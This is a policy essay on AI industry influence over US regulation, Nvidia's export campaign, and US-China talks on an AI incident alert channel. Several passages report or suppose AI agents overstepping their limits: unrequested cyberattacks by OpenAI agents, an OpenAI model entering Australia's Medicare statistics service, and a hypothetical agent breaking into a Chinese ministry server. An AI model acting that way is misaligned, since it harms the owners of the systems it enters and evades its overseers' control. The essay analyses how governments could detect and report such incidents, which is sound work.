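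Researchers have mostly studied how industry influence might work, without measuring its effect on particular policies. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. These are experts' opinions about how companies gain influence. To measure that influence, researchers would also need to know what officials would have done without it.

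#### Registered lobbying

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Their total since the beginning of 2024 is about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in 2026. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, also cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of which aim to reduce harm, so AI companies would have plenty to lobby about even if they had no views on China.

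Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than most AI specialists. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI almost doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

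These totals cover everything from data centres to child safety, so they can't show how much money supports any one framing. They also combine companies with opposing aims. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about selling chips to China, and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter.

China has no comparable public record of lobbying. Chinese companies depend heavily on the state for permits, finance and protection, and officials can punish them without going through a court. The Chinese government probably influences companies more than the US government does, but outsiders can't put a monetary figure on that influence.

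#### The midterm elections

Much larger sums went into the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI companies, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and related groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

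The money went to two competing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

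The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who ran in the Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, or 42% of their primary spending.

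Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was less useful than it looks if the aim was to scare politicians away from regulating AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but in the most expensive contest of the year, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as the other side and lost.

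After the primaries both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculates from federal records that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where a donor can please a future member of Congress but has little effect on who wins. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

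Most Republicans backed by either network in close races also lost. Voters might have been punishing AI money, but Democrats did well generally that night, so the results don't show whether the money hurt these candidates. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money may still affect policy without changing elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committees favouring lighter regulation wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores could decide not to propose any AI rules. Researchers would have trouble detecting that effect because there is no record of bills that nobody introduces.

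#### Access to the president

Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies focused first on President Trump, joining other industries in giving millions of dollars for his inauguration, and that they got clear "returns" in policy. The timing fits this claim, but Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order before they donated.

Executives have also travelled with Trump. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were in Riyadh during his visit in May 2025, when Nvidia announced a large sale of chips to a Saudi company. That week the administration cancelled a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to much of the world, including Saudi Arabia. For Nvidia, such a trip combines lobbying with ordinary business, because the customer and the officials who can approve the sale are in the same place.

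Some officials come from the industry. Trump's first AI adviser, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist, and in November 2025 the New York Times counted 449 AI-related investments he still held. Sacks rejected the newspaper's account. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had worked for the AI company Scale AI. Some officials also move into the industry. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, later joined Anthropic.

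Business ties can shape an appointee's outlook without a bribe or even a conscious favour. Someone who has spent ten years funding start-ups probably knows dozens of founders who were delayed by regulation and few people who were protected by it. The president may have chosen him for that outlook, in which case the tie is evidence of what the president already wanted.

### Nvidia's campaign for sales to China

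Nvidia has more to lose than almost any other American company from the fear that the United States will fall behind China in AI. It once dominated the Chinese market for AI chips, and it responded to American export controls by designing less powerful chips that complied.

Huang argued that export controls were a bad way to win the rivalry with China, not that officials should stop thinking about rivalry. If Chinese developers can't buy American chips, he said, they will buy Huawei's, write their software for those chips and eventually help Huawei compete around the world. He told reporters in May 2025 that the controls had been a failure. This argument let him support American dominance while asking for permission to sell to America's main rival.

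The campaign had mixed results:

- In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20, a chip it had designed for China, without a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell there.
- In July, after Huang met Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. It later demanded a share of the revenue.
- Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In October Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.
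- In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200, again for a share of the revenue.

The July reversal looks more like the result of corporate influence than most policy changes do, because it benefited a particular company, undid a decision only three months old and followed a meeting with the company's chief executive. But trade negotiations could also explain it. Washington was negotiating with Beijing over rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed badly, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal. Huang may have persuaded Trump that the United States would give up little by making the concession, or Trump may have needed something to offer and Nvidia was glad to supply it.

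Nvidia had more success changing American policy than recovering its Chinese sales. Chinese officials had their own reason to fear depending on American chips, since Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply. Once both governments see chips as a source of power, a company can lose its market even after persuading one of them.

#### The resignation of Jensen Huang

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned that day as president, chief executive and board member, with immediate effect. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over temporarily.

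Huang's resignation followed two weeks of reports about his private life, which Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*. The most serious concerned an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company, with whom Huang had had a relationship. The New York Times reported that US intelligence believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to spy on him. The allegation doesn't accuse Huang of working for China. He admitted in a memo to employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The board opened an independent investigation and expressed confidence in him. He resigned four days later, after the New York Times reported a second relationship, with an executive who worked directly under him. The board's statement thanked him and didn't mention the allegations.

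Nothing in these reports shows that Chinese intelligence shaped Nvidia's position on exports. The company had argued for access to China for years, and commercial interest is enough to explain why. Whether export controls work also depends on chips and software, not on Huang's conduct. The affair may still matter a great deal politically, because opponents of chip sales can now connect Nvidia's campaign with a spy story, and the company has lost an advocate who could speak to the president directly. Nvidia had lost roughly $600 billion in market value after the investigation began, and its shares fell by up to another 10% on the news of the resignation.

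### Developers that warn about their own products

Several AI developers emphasise AI's dangers, whereas they would probably play them down if business interests simply favoured the opportunity framing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and might outrun people's ability to control it, and that a group of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

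Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access employees have, so the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. This last step is a form of joint risk management with China. Amodei acknowledges that some steps may be much harder than others.

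He still describes AI's benefits at length, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. The opportunity framing and the risk framing can both serve a developer's interests, because both present its product as enormously important. Claiming that AI is ordinary software would hurt the developer's share price more than either framing would.

#### The request for an antitrust waiver

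Amodei's second step could conflict with American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. A promise by several companies to release better products more slowly could be such an agreement. Amodei therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work.

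Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. The complaint cites the favourable responses that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave to Amodei's essay on the day he published it. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

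To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives can say in public that slowing down would be wise without promising one another anything. The July statement also describes the problem in the race models, which is the fear of slowing down alone. Antitrust law treats that fear as healthy competition. This is right for most products, because customers benefit when companies keep competing hard, but the argument is weaker when a product can harm people who never bought it.

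The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation. So even if they win, the United States could impose limits by law, including limits it had agreed with China. But a win would make private agreements riskier, and American restraint would depend more on the government, which has so far refused to require it.

Officials in Washington responded coldly to the request. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticises technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.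 The administration called the bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the waiver in Amodei's essay, which would cover only conversations.

#### Do warnings protect the companies that give them?

Critics on the left share this suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting him set its pace. Anthropic was winning that race when he wrote, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

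The charge that warnings are self-serving combines several claims, and they don't all fit the evidence equally well.

A company might support safety rules because they raise barriers to new competitors. If required tests cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on them, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40%. Many regulations have this effect. But Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would have little reason to support that threshold.

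A slowdown could also preserve the leader's position, depending on how the rule is designed. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and every company has to work at half speed. The follower then needs a year, rather than six months, to reach the point where the leader is now. If the rule instead requires three months of extra testing only for models more capable than any on the market, it delays the leader while the follower catches up. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown needn't sacrifice commercial advantage, which suggests he doesn't expect Anthropic to give up much.

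Finally, a warning can also serve as advertising, because customers who hear that a model is too dangerous to release also learn that it is powerful. That doesn't explain why a company would invite outsiders to look for problems and publish them, though it may calculate that a good report is worth the risk. President Trump, by contrast, asked why AI leaders would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", but companies that ask for rules presumably expect to survive them.

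A company can benefit from a true warning, as smoke alarm makers do. The motives of AI executives are therefore a good reason to let someone else write the rules and check the evidence, but we can infer little from them about how dangerous AI is. Amodei's proposals leave part of that work to outsiders. In November he followed his essay with a set of principles for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

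### Why officials might be optimistic without lobbying

Governments have their own reasons to favour AI, the simplest being economic growth. African governments hope AI will bring growth too, though few have large domestic AI companies to lobby them. Foreign companies also lobby, but this probably doesn't explain all 90 countries' signatures on the New Delhi declaration. In the United States, investment in data centres supports jobs and share prices now, while most of the dangers would come later, possibly under another president.

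Military strength explains the fear of losing better than it explains optimism. A defence official would worry about Chinese AI even if no American company made money from AI. Ideology matters as well, since the Trump administration has cut regulation in many industries. Ideology also helps explain why the administration turned down several of the world's richest companies when they asked for help with a slowdown, which lobbying alone doesn't explain.

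Trump's optimism about AI is hard to explain as just an attempt to please voters, who are more worried than he sounds. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Stan reports that in November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

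Someone can tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast and still vote on prices or immigration. People who object to a data centre are often worried about their electricity bills rather than about AI escaping human control, and many would probably dislike China taking the lead. The poll question about speed doesn't cover whether the United States should slow down if China doesn't. So a government that presents AI as an opportunity is out of step with public opinion, but it may not lose many votes over it.

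The gap between policy and opinion is consistent with business influence but does not prove it. Better evidence would come from cases where the expected outcome depends on whether businesses influenced policymakers or policymakers already agreed with them.

- **Conflicts between companies.** If money decides, the bigger spender should usually win. Anthropic spent more than Nvidia on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, yet the administration had already opened the Chinese market further to Nvidia and later dismissed the waiver Anthropic wanted. This counts against a simple link between spending and results, although a chief executive's access to the president doesn't appear in lobbying reports.
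- **Requests that go against an official's beliefs.** A government that dislikes regulation doesn't need persuading to regulate less. If it adopted a rule it had opposed after companies asked for it, influence would be much more likely. The antitrust waiver was such a request, and it got nowhere.
- **Details that help one company.** A general belief in free markets can explain why an administration loosens export controls. It can't explain why the administration would set a technical limit just above a particular company's best-selling chip. Drafts and records of meetings could show where such a number came from.
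- **Changes in access.** When an official with industry ties leaves, or a company loses a well-connected chief executive, its influence should weaken while its arguments stay the same.

Huang's departure is a test of the last kind. If Washington keeps approving Nvidia's sales to China under a chief executive who doesn't know the president, officials probably believe the argument for selling. A tighter policy would be harder to interpret, since the scandal could have both ended Nvidia's access to the president and changed officials' minds about the chips.

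## What official talks have agreed and how an incident alert would work

Companies can lobby for or against cooperation with China, but only governments can open an official line for warnings or promise to keep humans in charge of weapons. American and Chinese officials have begun work on both since 2023, though their accounts of what they agreed don't always match.

### Talks under Biden

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The White House said afterwards that both leaders wanted to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Fudan University describes the outcome as a consensus on launching an intergovernmental dialogue. The two leaders also restored high-level military contact, which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

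American and Chinese officials held their first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called it "candid and constructive" and the Chinese "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. At the meeting, the Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the talks' outcomes modest. Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, says the talks produced no significant results but identified areas of risk that needed more work.

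The choice of delegates helps explain why the Geneva talks produced no results. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. If an American expert had asked how Chinese laboratories test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a diplomat who handles relations with Washington probably couldn't have answered, but could have explained in detail why China objects to chip controls.

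The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames both sides. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Asia Society thinks technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in the talks as a whole. When the administration changed, the channel disappeared, and so did the State Department post of one of the delegation's leaders. The two accounts are compatible if American experts attended but had no authority to commit anyone. If the Asia Society is right, better-matched delegations would have improved the conversation but would not have made the talks last, because neither government had an office with both the knowledge and the power to follow up.

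When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they stated that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Sullivan writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly any reasonable person would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. China distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and agreeing meant departing from the position of Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. The official Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point about human control.

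### Talks under Trump

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Bessent had already said much the same, but the Asia Society noted that Washington issued no parallel statement.

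Bessent expected the two countries to start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, within four to eight weeks, but it took about 18. In July neither government had settled who would attend, and Chinese officials needed another month to decide which ministries to send, according to Quartz (2026). One of its sources said that China wanted technical rather than political talks. If so, this was the reverse of the mismatch at Geneva, because this time the Americans put a senior politician in charge.

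Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first official talks solely on AI since Trump returned to office. Officials held it in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry instead described it as a first AI dialogue within the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

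The advantage of attaching AI to the trade talks is that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, were already meeting regularly and could take a proposal straight to their presidents. But the Treasury hasn't traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Bessent has a small staff. Trade negotiators also routinely exchange concessions. If they offer the incident channel in return for lower tariffs, either side could withhold it when a trade dispute gets worse.

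At the New York talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi approved an incident channel when they met in Washington a few days later. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, but otherwise found no major breakthroughs.

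### Two accounts of the same agreements

The American and Chinese governments describe what they agreed in different words. The table compares their public accounts from September and November 2026.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **Next round** | "By November 2026" | In November |
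| **What the channel is for** | "SI incidents" | AI-related incidents |
| **Role of the UN** | Talks must not drift towards global governance | The UN should be the main channel for governing AI |
| **Military decisions** | Humans must take part in major ones | No specific agreement, only a call for AI to stay under human control |

The American wording on the talks comes from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) doesn't mention this and uses "AI", as Guo still did two days later.

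The choice of name could affect which accidents count. Hardly any accident so far would be an "SI incident" in the usual sense of superintelligence, but Trump uses the term for all AI, so the White House presumably means something broader. "AI-related incidents" could include a robot taxi hitting a cyclist, though neither government is likely to want an urgent alert about that. Officials deciding whether to send a warning need clearer criteria than either phrase provides.

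The disagreement about the UN is more substantial. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). Guo said that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to talk to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The two governments don't need to settle this to alert each other, but the disagreement would become a problem if China wanted to bring other countries into the channel or give the UN a copy of each warning.

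#### The reported agreement on military decisions

After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. In the interview he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which is a much smaller category. He also did not explain what counts as being involved. The term covers a commander who chooses a target, and arguably also an officer who has ten seconds to stop an attack that a machine has planned.

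The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention such an agreement. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that AI always remains under human control. A longer version, Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), uses "security risks" instead. This may only be a difference in translation, since *anquan* can mean either. It also reports that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it doesn't mention military decisions either.

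Bessent may still have described the agreement accurately. Leaders often discuss more than their governments publish, and Xi's general call for human control is consistent with what Bessent reported. But China's accounts of Shenzhen contain nothing comparable to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which China included in its own summary of the Lima meeting. Until China publishes its version of the Shenzhen agreement, it can say that it promised less than the United States thinks.

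BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen. The short news digest doesn't list any, so it adds little to Bessent's account. According to the digest, Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

#### The November round and the Miami summit

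It is unclear whether officials held the round of talks due in November. On 10 November, Bessent said the meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still hadn't announced a separate date (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Neither China's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks after the trip, as Reuters reported them, mention a round of the dialogue or the incident channel.

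Whether another round of talks took place may depend on what counts as a round. Yonhap had read the White House's phrase "next exchange" as meaning the presidents' meeting in November. By that standard the exchange took place, since Trump and Xi discussed AI. But a few minutes of conversation between presidents can't replace a working meeting, because they won't compare test methods or decide who answers an incident alert.

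Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters reported that tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce would probably be left for that meeting, but mentioned no AI issue left for it (AsiaOne). In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations, which could include AI. The G20 is unlikely to produce broader AI rules, because Washington has asked its members not to govern AI.

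### An alert, step by step

The two governments have agreed that there should be a channel through which either side can promptly warn the other. Bessent said it was for "serious incidents" involving a country's own models. An alert would also require a company to notice that something went wrong and tell its government. That government would have to decide whether to warn the other country and then write a message, and the other government would have to work out what the message means and respond.

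Suppose an American company is training an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, to collect rainfall statistics. The agent guesses a weak password, enters a server at China's water ministry and copies some files about dams. Nobody told it to break in, but a Chinese security official could suspect that the United States is preparing to attack the dams.

#### Noticing the break-in and telling Washington

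The agreement on a channel doesn't settle how quickly a company should detect such an event. A company may run thousands of agents at once, and its records might show only that the agent in the water ministry's server completed its task. If the company looks only at the results of training, it might find the break-in months later or never.

A similar event has already happened in Australia. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the country's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

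The delay between the breach in June and Australia hearing about it in September was at least nine weeks and could have been almost four months. It isn't clear from those dates how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting. A company that notices a breach late needs better monitoring, while one that hesitates to report it needs a deadline. A faster line between governments would help with neither problem, and Australia, as a close American ally, was already easy to contact.

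If the company in the example did notice, it would have no single office to tell, because the American government hasn't put one in charge of such events. CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, knows the most about frontier models and has agreements to test those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. But the Asia Society points out that these agreements are voluntary and that CAISI can't control releases. An executive order of June 2026 encourages, but doesn't require, developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release a model. That access wouldn't necessarily reveal an accident during training.

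California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law is aimed mainly at events that kill or injure people or could lead to a catastrophe, so developers might not have to report an agent that quietly copied files from a foreign server.

The same step could also fail on the Chinese side. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Beijing can put far more pressure on a company than Washington can. But fear of punishment may lead people to hide an accident. Local officials concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in 2003, and a national government can't warn anyone about an event it doesn't know about.

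#### Deciding whether to tell Beijing

Neither government has published a threshold for incident alerts. The American proposal in New York covered incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent later spoke of "serious" ones. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kinds of notice each side would have to give the other.

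The most detailed public proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, predates the September agreement. Elmgren and Koh wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They define an AI incident as a single event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers human life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. The channel also wouldn't handle attacks that a government clearly carried out on purpose.

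This definition would keep the line free for emergencies, but it fits the water ministry case badly. The agent hurt nobody and damaged nothing, so the facts known to the company don't call for a large-scale response. The danger comes from how the event looks in Beijing. Elmgren and Koh include unintended cross-border effects among the risks the channel should focus on, so they would probably want it to cover this case. A separate criterion would help, requiring a government to send a warning if the other side could reasonably mistake the event for an attack, even if the damage is small.

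A low threshold also has a drawback. If each side sent a warning every time an agent tried a password on a foreign website, the officials on duty would soon stop reading carefully. The two sides could send minor cases in a weekly batch and keep the urgent line for those that involve government systems, power grids, hospitals or banks. Elmgren and Koh recommend regular non-emergency exchanges for a different reason, to make sure people on both sides still know how to use the channel when they need it.

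Someone also has to decide whether to send the warning. In the example, CAISI might understand the technical details and the State Department the diplomatic ones, while the National Security Agency might know whether the same server was already a target of American spying. If it was, a warning might lead Chinese investigators to examine the server and discover the American operation. American intelligence officials would therefore have a reason to delay the message, even if the company's agent had no connection to that operation.

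#### Writing the message and reading it

The governments haven't said who will staff the channel. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department should run the American end with CAISI's help, and China's foreign ministry should work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI there. Each end would then have someone who can speak for the government and someone who can understand the incident. The Asia Society thinks both governments currently keep that authority and expertise separate. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Chinese officials might wonder how far they can rely on CAISI's assurances.

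A useful first message about the water ministry could be short. It would identify the server, the time of entry and the addresses the agent used, and whether the company had stopped the agent. It would also include what the agent had copied, as far as anyone knew, and when the next message would follow. Elmgren and Koh want the two sides to agree in advance on a standard form that leaves out intelligence material and arguments about blame.

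China would learn something from even a short message: that its server has a weak password, which helps China, and that an American agent can find such passwords without being asked, which China may want to study. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. That seems feasible for most incidents, because the recipient needs to know what the agent did to its systems but not how the company trained it.

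The harder problem is that Beijing might not believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A spy agency caught inside the water ministry's server would also have a motive to falsely blame a runaway AI.

An early warning can make the explanation more credible. Suppose Chinese investigators initially see a 20% chance that such an intrusion is an accident. They think Washington would warn them before they noticed the intrusion in 80% of accidents, but in only 2% of spying operations, because a warning would expose the operation. An early warning would then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident to about 91%.

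Now suppose the investigators find the intruder first and complain. They expect Washington to call the intrusion an accident 90% of the time if it was one and 50% of the time if it wasn't. The same explanation then raises their estimate of the probability of an accident only from 20% to about 31%. These numbers are invented, and a spy agency that already has the files it wanted might send an early warning to cover its tracks. Still, a nine-week silence like the one before the notice to Australia would give China time to find the intruder and would make Washington's message less convincing when it came.

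#### Responding

No public document describes what either government should do after an alert. The water ministry would want to disconnect the server, preserve evidence and find out whether the agent had left anything behind. The best evidence would be the company's step-by-step records of the agent's actions. The company might refuse to give them to a foreign government, since they could reveal trade secrets and help someone sue it. Washington hasn't announced any rule that would settle whether the company could refuse.

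Public statements could also make an incident harder to resolve. If Chinese state media announced an American AI attack on the country's dams before the technical staff had spoken, Xi might find it hard to accept an innocent explanation later. The two governments could go a small step beyond opening a communication channel by agreeing to acknowledge every alert within an hour and to avoid public accusations for a day or two while their experts compare findings.

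In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Reviews are easy to neglect, but they would let the two sides fix a procedure that failed in a harmless incident before they needed it in a dangerous one.

### Why some crisis lines worked

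American and Soviet leaders faced a similar problem during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when an important message from Moscow took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. Later agreements dealt with other kinds of misunderstanding. China and the United States eventually set up their own lines, and these arrangements have varied widely in how well they have worked.

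| Arrangement | Routine use | When relations were tense |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow hotline, 1963 | Hourly test messages | Leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Yearly meetings between the navies | The navies kept talking in the early 1980s |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Notices of missile launches, and later arms-control data | Russia went on sending launch notices after suspending a nuclear treaty in 2023 |
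| Beijing-Washington hotline, 1998 | Occasional calls | China didn't answer after crises in 1999 and 2001 |
| US-China Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | Calls that need 48 hours' notice | It lay unused in the crises of 2022 and 2023 |

The Moscow hotline was a teleprinter link. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced translation errors, and the written format gave the reader time to think. On 8 June 1967, the United States used the hotline much as an AI alert is meant to be used, to explain an action that looked hostile while it was still happening. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in the eastern Mediterranean, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing, so that Moscow wouldn't mistake them for an American entry into the Six-Day War.

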